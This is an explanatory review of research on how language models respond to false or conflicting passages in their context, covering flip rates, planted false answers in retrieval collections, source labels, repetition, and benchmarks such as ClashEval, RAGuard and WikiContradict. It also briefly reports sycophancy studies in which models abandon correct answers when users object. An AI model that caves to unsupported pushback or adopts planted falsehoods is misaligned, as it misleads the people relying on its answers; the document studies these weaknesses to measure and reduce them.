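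Two further experiments suggest that merely mentioning the remembered answer makes a model more likely to keep it. Masking that answer in the document reduced the models' chance of keeping it by at most 1.8 percentage points. Adding it after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%.

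Entity substitution hides parametric bias because it deletes every mention of the original answer. Natural misinformation often does mention the true account, if only to dismiss it, as the invented forum post about the Ukrainian monastery does. If parametric bias also applies to correct memories, that mention could help a model keep its correct answer. This is a guess, since Kortukov and colleagues studied only wrong memories, but it is one reason a substituted passage might mislead a model more than a real post would.

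### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Even researchers who agree on what a good answer is can report the damage from false passages in several ways. The simplest is the accuracy drop, which compares accuracy without the passage ("alone") and with it:

absolute accuracy drop = accuracy alone − accuracy with the passage

relative accuracy drop = absolute accuracy drop ÷ accuracy alone

The flip rate follows individual questions instead:

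flip rate = questions right alone but wrong with the passage ÷ questions right alone

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first alone and then with a false passage for each.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, an absolute drop of 25 points and a relative drop of 25/70, or 36%. But 30 of the 70 initially correct answers became wrong, so the flip rate is 30/70, or 43%. Accuracy falls by less because five initially wrong answers became correct. A second model with 25 losses and no gains would have the same accuracy drop but a flip rate of only 36%. The flip rate is the better measure of resistance because it excludes questions that the model could not answer initially.

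Gains occur in real tests too. Liu and colleagues call the flip rate the "misleading rate". On scientific terms, ChatGLM2 answered 66.5% of questions correctly alone and 36.1% with the edited passage, a relative drop of 46%. Its flip rate was 56%, which implies that it also gained about seven correct answers per 100 questions when given passages that supported the wrong answer. Each question had only two options, so some of these gains were probably lucky guesses.

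In research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to users, "flip rate" can instead mean the share of answers that change in any direction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that this figure counts corrections and capitulations alike. They challenged the answers of eleven leading models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore keeps two counts: right answers that a model gives up when a user objects without new information, and wrong answers that it corrects when it receives evidence. Tests with passages can likewise report a flip rate for false passages and a correction rate for true ones. Context utilisation scores such as ACU and BCU instead measure movement towards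 the supplied text, whether or not it is true.

Even when added text makes no claim, it can make a model less accurate on some questions without lowering its average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (July 2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without this text and 20 with it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy stayed at 78.0%, but its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 19.7 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Improvements on other questions offset these losses. GPT-5.5 was steadier. On each of four question sets, its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by between 4 and 12 points.

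Some of this variation would occur anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues resampled the answers given without the extra text to estimate how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that amount from their figures. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the remaining effect but did not remove it. The affected questions differed from model to model, with almost no correlation between models, so researchers could not solve the problem by dropping a few fragile questions from a benchmark.

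The added words were meaningless, so these results show that some flips in a test with false passages may come from extra text alone. They do not measure how often a falsehood misleads a model. Asking each question several times helps separate known answers from lucky guesses, and a second run with irrelevant passages of the same length shows how many answers change without any falsehood. If 4 of the 70 known answers in the invented example also flipped with irrelevant text, the false claims would account for roughly 26 of the 30 losses, and the flip rate due to falsehood would be about 37% rather than 43%.

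## How models respond to machine-made false passages

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, an early study of the damage synthetic text can do, Pan and colleagues (2023) had a language model write false passages and added them to the collection that question-answering systems searched. The systems' performance fell by up to 87%. Because this result does not show which feature of the passages misled the systems, later researchers have varied features such as a passage's fluency, the size of its error or the source it names, and measured how often models still give the answer they learned in training.

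### Fluent passages and swapped names

Xie and colleagues compared entity substitution with model-written text. They first asked eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, to answer questions from memory and write a passage supporting each answer. They then contradicted each answer both by swapping the name in the model's own passage and by having ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer. They dropped items where the new passage did not clearly support its answer, and items where a model changed its answer when given its own passage, since its memory of that answer was probably not firm. Other researchers later compared the resulting dataset, ConflictQA, with evidence from the web.

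When a false passage was made by swapping a name, the models often gave their remembered answer despite an instruction to use the passage, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They usually switched to the false answer when a model had written the passage. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer only 3.7% of the time when two passages contradicted it, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2.

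These low figures are not flip rates, however, because Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. For those questions, the contradictory passage gives the true answer. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, ChatGPT answered Martin Ransohoff from memory, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. ChatGPT initially got 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrong, about as many as it got right, so the low figures partly reflect cases in which the model accepted a correction.

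It is also unclear whether the written passages were so effective because they read more smoothly than the edited ones or because they gave reasons and details. A further test suggests that the details matter. When ChatGPT had one full passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it chose the contradictory answer 56.7% of the time. Cutting the contradictory passage down to the bare answer lowered that share to 18.8%, while cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

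Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same effect of supporting text in 31 open models, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen3 and Ministral 3. Their basic test puts one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question about Poland's capital. Every model became more likely to give the false answer when they replaced that sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

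In a further test, a paragraph about plant cells, which did not support the claim, was inserted between the single false sentence and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect, reducing the share by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral 3 models. The effect of a written passage therefore does not seem to come from its length alone, since only text that supported the claim had a consistent effect across all 31 models.

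### The size of the error

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions based on real pages about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They then altered the answer in each page to produce versions ranging from nearly right to absurd. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, substantially or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

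Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from their own. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It still answered 20 mg when the page was altered to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the page said 45 mg. A user would probably also find 45 mg easier to believe than 300 mg, so the errors that models adopt may be the ones that people are least likely to catch.

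Models differed widely in how often they replaced a correct answer with a false one from the page. The table also shows how often they accepted a correct page when their own answer was wrong.

| Model | Adopted a false answer, own answer right | Adopted a true answer, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
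| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true pages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often, so Claude Opus was not simply ignoring documents. Llama 3 accepted false pages less often than GPT-4o, but in another 26.3% of cases it gave neither its own correct answer nor the page's false one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The rates also depend on the mix of subtle and absurd errors, and would probably have been higher with only subtle ones. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more errors than a model would encounter in practice.

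### The strength of the memory

A model's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it adopts the page's answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer before it saw the page. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the page's answer, depending on the topic.

One simple remedy is to have the model answer once with the page and once without it. A program then keeps the answer with the higher confidence, after adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when they have a page to read. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer despite a correct page, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Some of these errors are hard to avoid because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

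Models might also be less likely to change their answers about famous subjects, which appear more often in their training data. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept that answer about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects, and less often for obscure ones. Fouilhé and colleagues tested for the same pattern with capital cities, measuring a country's fame by how often its name appears in ordinary text. They found the pattern in 17 of the 31 models they tested, but not in Qwen3-14B or in Qwen3-32B, the largest of the 31. They suggest that models trained on enough text may learn even obscure capitals well, though their measure of fame may not reflect how often countries appear in Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

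Larger models in the same experiments kept their remembered answers more often, partly because small models often had no correct answer to keep. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false sentence before the question. The link between size and resistance was strongest for facts of this kind, such as authors and company founders. It was weaker for capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models knew well.

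Instruction training can make models more or less likely to keep their remembered answers. The instruction-trained Ministral 3 models kept theirs 20.9 points more often than the versions trained only to predict text, while the corresponding Qwen3 models kept theirs 12.7 points less often. The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often the model gave its remembered answer by as much as 95 points. (The paper's abstract puts the largest such change at 80 points.) A single prompt can therefore give a very misleading idea of how firmly a model holds a fact.

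### The named source and repetition

Real documents usually come with an author or publisher, so *Whose Facts Win?* tested how source labels affect a model's choice between conflicting facts. It gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that differed in one fact about a fictional person, building or event. The models first chose between the tables without any source, then chose again after each table received an invented one, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media user. Since only the labels changed, any change in the models' choices must come from them.

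The models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers usually matched this behaviour. But in 38 of 195 comparisons the answers significantly favoured the other source, so asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict which it will follow.

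Repetition outweighed these preferences. When two social media users supported one version in separate, identical tables and a government agency supported the other, all 13 models switched to the social media version. The same happened when both tables came from a single user. But when one table listed both users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's version. The number of sources had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the repeated text itself.

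Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually didn't restore the original order of preference. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repeated tables, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better, reducing the bias by up to 79.2%. All these tests required models to choose immediately between fixed options, so they don't show whether a model that could reason first would notice that the second table was a copy.

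This also complicates Xie and colleagues' finding that models tend to side with the majority of the passages they receive. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 43.0% of the time. Adding one more passage against that answer reduced the figure to 30.0%, and adding one more in its favour raised it to 86.2%. Xie and colleagues described this as following the herd, but some of it may instead be an effect of repetition, because the passages on each side restated the same answer.

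Adding related text can also make a model less likely to adopt a falsehood. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered page, GPT-4o abandoned 38.3% of its correct answers for the page's false ones, down from 58.2% with the page alone. Claude Opus improved less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it also accepted fewer corrections from accurate pages, 77.8% compared with 90.1%.

### Style and kind of error

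Peng and colleagues built the MisBench dataset to compare writing styles and the three kinds of error in Su and colleagues' *CONFLICTBANK*: plain factual errors, claims dated to the future, and names given a different meaning. They tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

In one test, models judged whether a passage was misinformation. When the passages contained errors about single facts the model knew, GPT-4o correctly flagged 91.4% of them and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 14.2%. GPT-4o still flagged 88.2% when it did not know the fact. Peng and colleagues attribute such results to inconsistencies that models can spot in the passage itself. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have been quick to call any passage misinformation. The score counts only false passages, so a model that flagged every passage would get 100%.

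The models did best on the claims dated to the future, where GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B both scored about 99%. A passage that reports events from a future year as fact is easy to reject, so these scores don't show that the models can recognize real outdated pages.

In a second test, the models were given one false passage and asked a question they had already answered correctly. Every model in this comparison kept its correct answer less than 20% of the time. They did much better when they also received a true passage, and larger models favoured the true one more strongly. Peng and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing two accounts than at judging one alone. Their remedy, based on this idea, has the model look up the subject in Wikipedia, write its own account and compare it with the suspect passage. This raised the share of factual errors that Gemma 2 2B caught from 34.7% to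 82.7%.

False passages written like a Wikipedia entry or scientific reference misled models most on questions that depended on one fact, while news reports and confident language were more misleading on questions that required combining two. The claim stayed the same across styles, so this is fairly direct evidence that style matters. The effects may be small, though, because the researchers rescaled the results to make the differences between styles easier to see.

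Having a true passage alongside the false one also helps only up to a point. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* includes 1,004 misinformation items with an average of 2.7 passages each, drawn from *CONFLICTBANK* and from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. GPT-5, which wrote the conflicting evidence for the SciFact items, answered 61.5% of all the misinformation items correctly, compared with 54.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staying close to the supplied text is little help when some of it is false. Gemini scored lower than GPT-5 even though the text supported 89.9% of the claims in its answers, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5.

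These scores are lower than Peng and colleagues' results might suggest, but the questions in the two tests were selected differently. Peng and colleagues used questions that a model could already answer, so its memory could help it choose between the passages. The newer test scores every item, including scientific claims that a model may be unable to judge from memory. GPT-5 also wrote some of the false evidence it was tested on, which makes its lead over the other models harder to interpret.

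### Instructions and a check on the edits

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer or specialized systems under tight controls. They took a passage that supported the true answer and changed one assertion so that it supported a chosen false answer of the same type. They included only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage, and counted a wrong answer only if it matched the planted one. This rate is slightly stricter than a flip rate, which would also count other new errors.

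Each system received the same passages under two instructions. The first told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The second told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives the average share of correct answers that systems replaced with the planted answer, on trivia questions and US medical licensing exam questions.

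| Systems | Trivia, documents first | Trivia, own knowledge first | Medical, documents first | Medical, own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained to use search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Telling the systems to put the documents first increased the damage for every system, as expected from such an instruction, with little sign of a benefit. With unaltered trivia passages, the hosted models were on average no more accurate when given this instruction. Zhou and colleagues examined this more closely with 500 questions and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. The instruction made them adopt the planted answer 14.0 and 9.7 points more often, respectively, but did not measurably increase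 how often they used a true passage to correct their own mistakes.

The models trained to search were misled most often, even when told to prefer their own knowledge. Their training may have taught them to rely on whatever a search returns, but they also differ from the other models in ways besides training, so the comparison can't confirm this. The researchers also turned off live search and supplied the passages themselves, so the models couldn't check other sources.

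A careless edit can make a passage contradictory or change what it is about, so two annotators independently checked 1,000 edited passages. They judged whether each passage supported the false answer, still addressed the same relation, read fluently and contained no trace of the true answer. A third annotator settled disagreements. In all, 88.1% of the edits met all four criteria. Removing the edits that failed slightly widened the average gap between the two instructions, from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so the faulty edits had not produced the gap. The check is still useful for interpreting other benchmarks, because about one edit in eight was faulty even in this carefully built set.

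### Cause and effect, and results that disagree

The main strength of these tests is that a false passage can be compared with a true version of itself, which a misleading post found on the web lacks. In their 500-question check, Zhou and colleagues gave the two small models both versions of each passage. On questions the models could answer alone, they gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time after reading the true version and between 50.5% and 64.5% of the time after reading the edited one, depending on the model and instruction. Because the two versions differed in only one assertion, the edit must have caused the increase. *Whose Facts Win?* supports an equally direct conclusion about source labels.

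This kind of control covers only the feature that the researchers changed, and the size of an effect can depend on anything they held fixed. Estimates of how often models accept false passages vary widely. GPT-5.6 adopted the planted trivia answer about 20% of the time when Zhou and colleagues told it to put the documents first. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the slightly older GPT-5.5 almost always adopted a false sentence when it had no instruction about which source to trust. The two experiments used different questions and prompts. Zhou and colleagues also edited passages that were otherwise written around the true answer. Their annotators checked that the true answer itself was gone, but an indirect clue, like the Washington Monument in the passage about London, could remain and help a model reject the planted answer.

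Results on the order of the evidence conflict more directly. With one passage on each side, Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured the first, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B favoured the second, and GPT-4 hardly responded to the order. PaLM 2 kept its remembered answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72.2% when that passage came second. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports a bias towards earlier evidence. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B summarized passages about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence on its summary.

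Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with short answers. Across their 15 systems, a false answer misled models most often when it was near the end of a passage. In the 500-question check, which moved the whole passage, the false passage also did the most harm when it came last among the documents. Models may use the input differently when they write a summary than when they give a short answer. Until someone tests both tasks with the same models and passages, a benchmark that always puts the false text in the same place could make one model look more robust than another only because of that placement.

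## How models respond to misleading text written by people

Text that people wrote for their own purposes has no matching true version, so researchers who test models on it have to decide which texts mislead. How they decide can greatly affect the results.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard from Reddit posts and PolitiFact's verdicts on political claims. It contains 1,333 true claims and 1,315 false ones, so guessing would score about 50%.

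The labels come from a fact-checking test in which GPT-4 judged whether each post agreed with the claim. "Misleading" posts led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, "supporting" posts led it to the right one, and "irrelevant" posts were not specific enough for a verdict. Most posts (72.5%) were irrelevant, while 16.4% were supporting and 11.1% were misleading.

One candidate claimed that American manufacturers had added about 500,000 jobs in three years, after shedding jobs for more than ten. PolitiFact rated this "true". The Reddit search produced ten posts, of which five are labelled misleading, five irrelevant and none supporting. A model under test judges the claim first from memory, then with posts that a search step picks from the whole collection, as in an ordinary RAG system. It also judges the claim with the posts already linked to it, either all ten or only the five misleading ones. The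 five settings in the test are variants of these steps. When the model gets only the misleading posts, everything it reads has already led GPT-4 to answer "false", so it can get the claim right only by relying on its memory or by spotting a weakness in the posts.

Models did badly in this last setting. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.3% with no posts and 46.0% with misleading ones, and Claude 3.5 fell from 74.5% to 36.0%, which is worse than guessing. The average relative fall in accuracy was 43.5% across all eight models, or 46.5% without OLMo-1B, a very small open model.

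Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, which checks whether retrieved documents are relevant before the model uses them. It did not solve the problem, probably because a misleading post about factory jobs is still relevant to questions about factory jobs, so it passes the check.

The models seemed particularly susceptible to overtly misleading posts. This is a little surprising because Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to reject an altered number the more absurd it was. The difference may be that a model can compare a drug dose with what it learned in training, but may have learned too little about a candidate's claim from 2012 to contradict a confident post.

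### What the "misleading" label measures

The low scores are partly a result of how the posts were labeled. If GPT-4 took the same exam again on the "misleading" posts, it would score close to zero. GPT-4o scored much higher, at 46.0%, presumably because its test also let it use its memory. The fall from 67.3% suggests that posts can override what a model would otherwise have answered, but the size of the fall depends heavily on having selected posts that misled a similar model.

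Zeng and colleagues reply that other models largely agreed with GPT-4's labels. They report kappa values of 0.79 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 means two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. This is fairly good evidence that the labels do not just reflect GPT-4's quirks. It does not remove the circularity, because the models largely agree, so posts chosen for misleading GPT-4 will mislead the others too. Agreement among models also does not establish that a careful person would be misled.

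The labels are another reason for doubt. UCSC-IRKM, the lab at the University of California, Santa Cruz that released the dataset, lists the labels for each claim. The table shows the label counts for the first 100 claims, excluding irrelevant posts.

| Verdict on the claim | Supporting posts (GPT-4 was right) | Misleading posts (GPT-4 was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| True (67 claims) | 42 | 81 |
| False (33 claims) | 54 | 4 |

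Of the 85 misleading labels, 81 belong to true claims. GPT-4 answered "false" for 135 of these 181 posts, so it was nearly always right about false claims and usually wrong about true ones. The claims are in alphabetical order and many of the first 100 begin with a number, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the dataset. If they are similar, the hardest setting in RAGuard mostly measures how often models reject true claims. It is a much weaker test of how often they accept false ones, which is most people's main worry about misinformation.

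The exam makes this pattern likely. A candidate's claim often includes an exact figure or applies to a particular date, so a post can contradict it without being misleading. For example, the claim "As president, Barack Obama has never visited Israel" was correct when the candidate made it, but Obama went there in March 2013. A later post that accurately described the trip would contradict the claim, and GPT-4's answer would cause the post to be labeled misleading. Two other claims put the number of US veterans who take their own lives each day at 22 and at 20. Both are rated "true", presumably because each candidate used the best estimate at the time, so a post that correctly gave one figure would contradict the other claim.

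Two claims about buying guns online show the same thing. The claim that a violent felon can buy a gun over the internet without a background check is rated true, and seven of its ten posts are labelled misleading. The claim that anybody can buy any weapon, including machine guns, with hardly any regulation is rated false, and eight of its nine posts are labelled supporting. Posts explaining that US law restricts gun sales would produce both results. They would be equally accurate in both cases but would count as misinformation only when paired with the first claim.

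Some of the 1,812 Reddit posts labeled misleading surely contain misinformation. Finding out how many would require fact-checking the posts themselves, which would cost far more than asking GPT-4.

Comparing models with people could also help, because posts that people recognize as misleading are a fairer test than posts that would fool anyone. Zeng and colleagues found that people did better than the models, but their study had only four participants and 64 items. With 64 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the four participants may know more or less about American politics than most people. The study makes it plausible that a careful reader can judge such posts correctly, but it does not reliably show how much better people are than models.

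### Ordinary search results from Reddit

Most models lost only a few points when a search step chose the posts. This setting is a better guide to how a fact-checking system that searched Reddit would perform, because the misleading posts are mixed in with all the others. Only 788 of the claims have any misleading post linked to them, and most of the posts a search could return are irrelevant.

Still, the posts did more harm than good, even though supporting posts outnumber misleading ones by about three to two. One reason may be that Claude 3.5 judged about three claims correctly from memory for every one it got wrong, so misleading posts could lower its score on many more claims than supporting posts could raise it. The same collection might help a weaker model, or a strong one judging claims about events too recent to be in its training data.

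Better text can make fact-checking much easier for models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scored models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight. Standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone. Every model improved when a retrieval system supplied curated material, with gains ranging from 0.26 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.66 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine retrieved items. The choice of text affected scores far more than the choice of model. Within the Llama 3.2 family, larger models gained more from the curated text.

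These scores aren't comparable with RAGuard's percentages, and material curated for fact-checking may come close to stating the verdict, which would make the task mostly reading comprehension. Still, the scores are evidence that retrieval doesn't always make models worse at judging political claims, and that the effect depends on what the system retrieves.

### Ordinary search results from Wikipedia

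A test on Wikipedia gave a much more encouraging result. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with the documents a search actually returns, since earlier researchers had mostly built noisy inputs by hand. They took 1,500 questions at random from three sets, including Natural Questions, and cut a 2024 copy of Wikipedia into 20 million pieces. Two search programs, one matching words and the other matching meaning, each supplied between 5 and 100 pieces per question. The pieces were arranged with the best match first, the best match last, or in random order. Eleven models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four versions of Llama 3.

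An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cao and colleagues then define three measures:

no-degradation rate = share of answers with documents that score at least as well as the answer without any

size robustness = share of answers that score at least as well as those with every smaller number of documents

order robustness = 1 − 2σ, averaged over questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the three orders

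If a model gets a question right in all three orders, or wrong in all three, σ is 0 and order robustness is 1. If it is right in two orders and wrong in the third, σ is about 0.47 and order robustness is 0.06. An average of 90% therefore means that the order changed the outcome for roughly one question in ten.

All 11 models scored above 80% on these measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call these results surprisingly good and conclude that developers can use RAG without worrying much about whether it works better than the model's memory, how many documents to include or how to order them. They add that the remaining errors could still matter in systems that must be very reliable.

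The no-degradation rate is lenient, however, because a question that a model gets wrong without documents can't get worse and so always counts as a success. The flip rate leaves such questions out. In about 14% of all cases, Mistral Large, one of the bigger models, lost an answer it had got right without documents. For a model that answers, say, 65% of the questions correctly from memory, this would be a flip rate of about 22%. Mistral Large did worse with Wikipedia documents than without them. Keeping the answers it had got right alone would have raised its accuracy with documents by about 12 percentage points.

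Larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently score higher on robustness. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was more robust overall than the 70B version. A model that starts with more correct answers has more that can become wrong, which is much the same reason given for Claude 3.5's results on the Reddit posts.

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompting methods. In one, the model drafted an answer from memory and then received the draft along with the documents. This made answers more stable, but it seemed to limit how much the model could gain from the documents. In the other, the model first picked out the relevant documents and then answered from those alone. Earlier work had found that a similar method helped when researchers inserted noise into the input, but here it made models no more robust. Cao and colleagues suspect that a real search returns useless documents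 that look relevant, which are harder to recognise than inserted noise. Corrective RAG had similar trouble with the Reddit posts, so filtering by relevance may generally be a weak defence against text that a search engine has already ranked as relevant.

### Why Reddit and Wikipedia gave different results

Both groups present their tests as more realistic than synthetic ones. Zeng and colleagues argue that clean or artificially altered documents make RAG systems look better than they are, while Cao and colleagues argue that specially designed misleading text makes models look worse than they are in practice, where documents usually come from credible sources.

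Differences in the source of the text explain much of the disagreement. Wikipedia contains errors, but most of its passages that fail to answer a question are irrelevant rather than false, and Cao and colleagues deliberately excluded cases where someone plants false facts in the collection. Their test therefore measures resistance to distraction more than to misinformation, and a model that passes it may still answer incorrectly when given a false article.

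The tasks also differ. For most of the Wikipedia questions, the right answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text, at least when the search returns many pieces, and the model has to find it. In RAGuard, the model has to judge whether a claim is true or false, and only 36.1% of the claims have any supporting posts. A model can easily ignore text that is unrelated to the answer to a Wikipedia question, but a post that discusses a political claim without confirming it may be enough to make the model lean towards "false".

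So the two results are compatible, and neither source represents the whole web. A system that searches an encyclopedia mainly needs to ignore irrelevant text, while one that searches forums also has to decide whom to believe. The scores on RAGuard's misleading posts alone cover the very unlikely case where a search returns nothing else, and the Wikipedia scores cover searches of a well-maintained collection.

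### When Wikipedia disagrees with itself

Even a well-maintained source like Wikipedia contains contradictions. For each one in the WikiContradict benchmark, Hou and colleagues give a model the two conflicting passages and ask a question to which the passages imply different answers. Since neither passage is known to be right, a correct response must give both answers, make clear that the passages conflict and avoid preferring one. A response that gives only one answer counts as partly correct.

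Hou and colleagues judged how five models from 2023 and 2024 responded to 48 of the items. Given just one of the two passages, the models answered in line with it between 82.9% and 97.6% of the time. Given both, they rarely mentioned the conflict. The table shows how often they gave a fully correct response with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt to consider that the passages might conflict.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider conflicts |
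|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Each of the 48 items is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, but Llama 3 70B's rise from 5 items to 21 is too large to dismiss. Most of the other responses were partly correct. Typically, a model used one passage and ignored the other, so a user would have received a confident answer with no sign that Wikipedia also gives a different one.

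Much of Llama 3's improvement came from obvious contradictions, such as two monks versus three, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On contradictions that need some reasoning, like the subtraction in the *Lusitania* item, its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6%. Contradictions that need reasoning make up 36% of the benchmark. Hou and colleagues object to synthetic datasets because swapping a name or number in a copied passage produces the obvious kind. Their results give this objection some support, at least for Llama 3, but GPT-4 Turbo did about equally badly on both kinds in this sample.

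Asking directly whether the passages contradicted each other seemed to work much better. GPT-4 Turbo identified the contradiction and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases, and Llama 3 70B in 77%. But when Hou and colleagues revised the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 Turbo identified only 44% of the pairs as consistent and Llama 3 only 48%. For the rest, the models gave false reasons why the passages conflicted. A developer who used either model to warn users about conflicting sources would have got false alarms for more than half of the consistent pairs. The high detection rates are therefore partly due to a tendency to report conflicts in any pair of passages, which a test with only contradictory passages would not reveal. The same tendency may have raised GPT-4o's scores in Peng and colleagues' test.

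Swapping the order of the two passages made little difference to any of the five models. This adds to the mixed findings on order from synthetic tests, although a test with 48 items could miss a moderate effect.

Human judging is slow, so Hou and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade seven models on all 253 items, with the prompt that mentions conflicts. Mistral 7B scored highest, at 50.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.0%. Mistral's score is probably much too high. On the 48 items that people had also judged, Llama 3 gave it 39.6%, while the human judges gave it 20.8%. Mistral often named both answers and then tried to explain the conflict away, and Llama 3 accepted this. GPT-4 Turbo's low score is more reliable, since human and automatic judges gave it similar marks. It often stuck to its own knowledge when a passage contradicted it, which lowered its score here but would be a strength if the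 passage were false.

### Misconceptions learned in training

Models also learn people's mistakes through training. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tests whether models repeat them. One of its questions is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that it can help.

Lin and colleagues then tested their explanation for the largest models' poor results, which was that these models were better at imitating human errors. They changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia that no longer invited a misconception. Larger models did better on these questions, so size seems to have hurt only where a popular error was more common on the web than the truth.

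TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Developers now train chatbots not just to continue text but to give answers that people rate as helpful and correct, so the original reason for larger models to do worse applies much less. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a model may score well today partly because it saw them in training.

The test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 is a better guide to current chatbots, because its propaganda narratives were only a few months old. On average, the chatbots debunked the propaganda about three-quarters of the time, a much better result than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 achieved with RAGuard's misleading posts. The models were newer, but their task was also easier in one important respect, because they could search the web, where reliable reports and fact-checks appear alongside the propaganda. RAGuard's hardest setting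 removes every post that had led GPT-4 to the right verdict.

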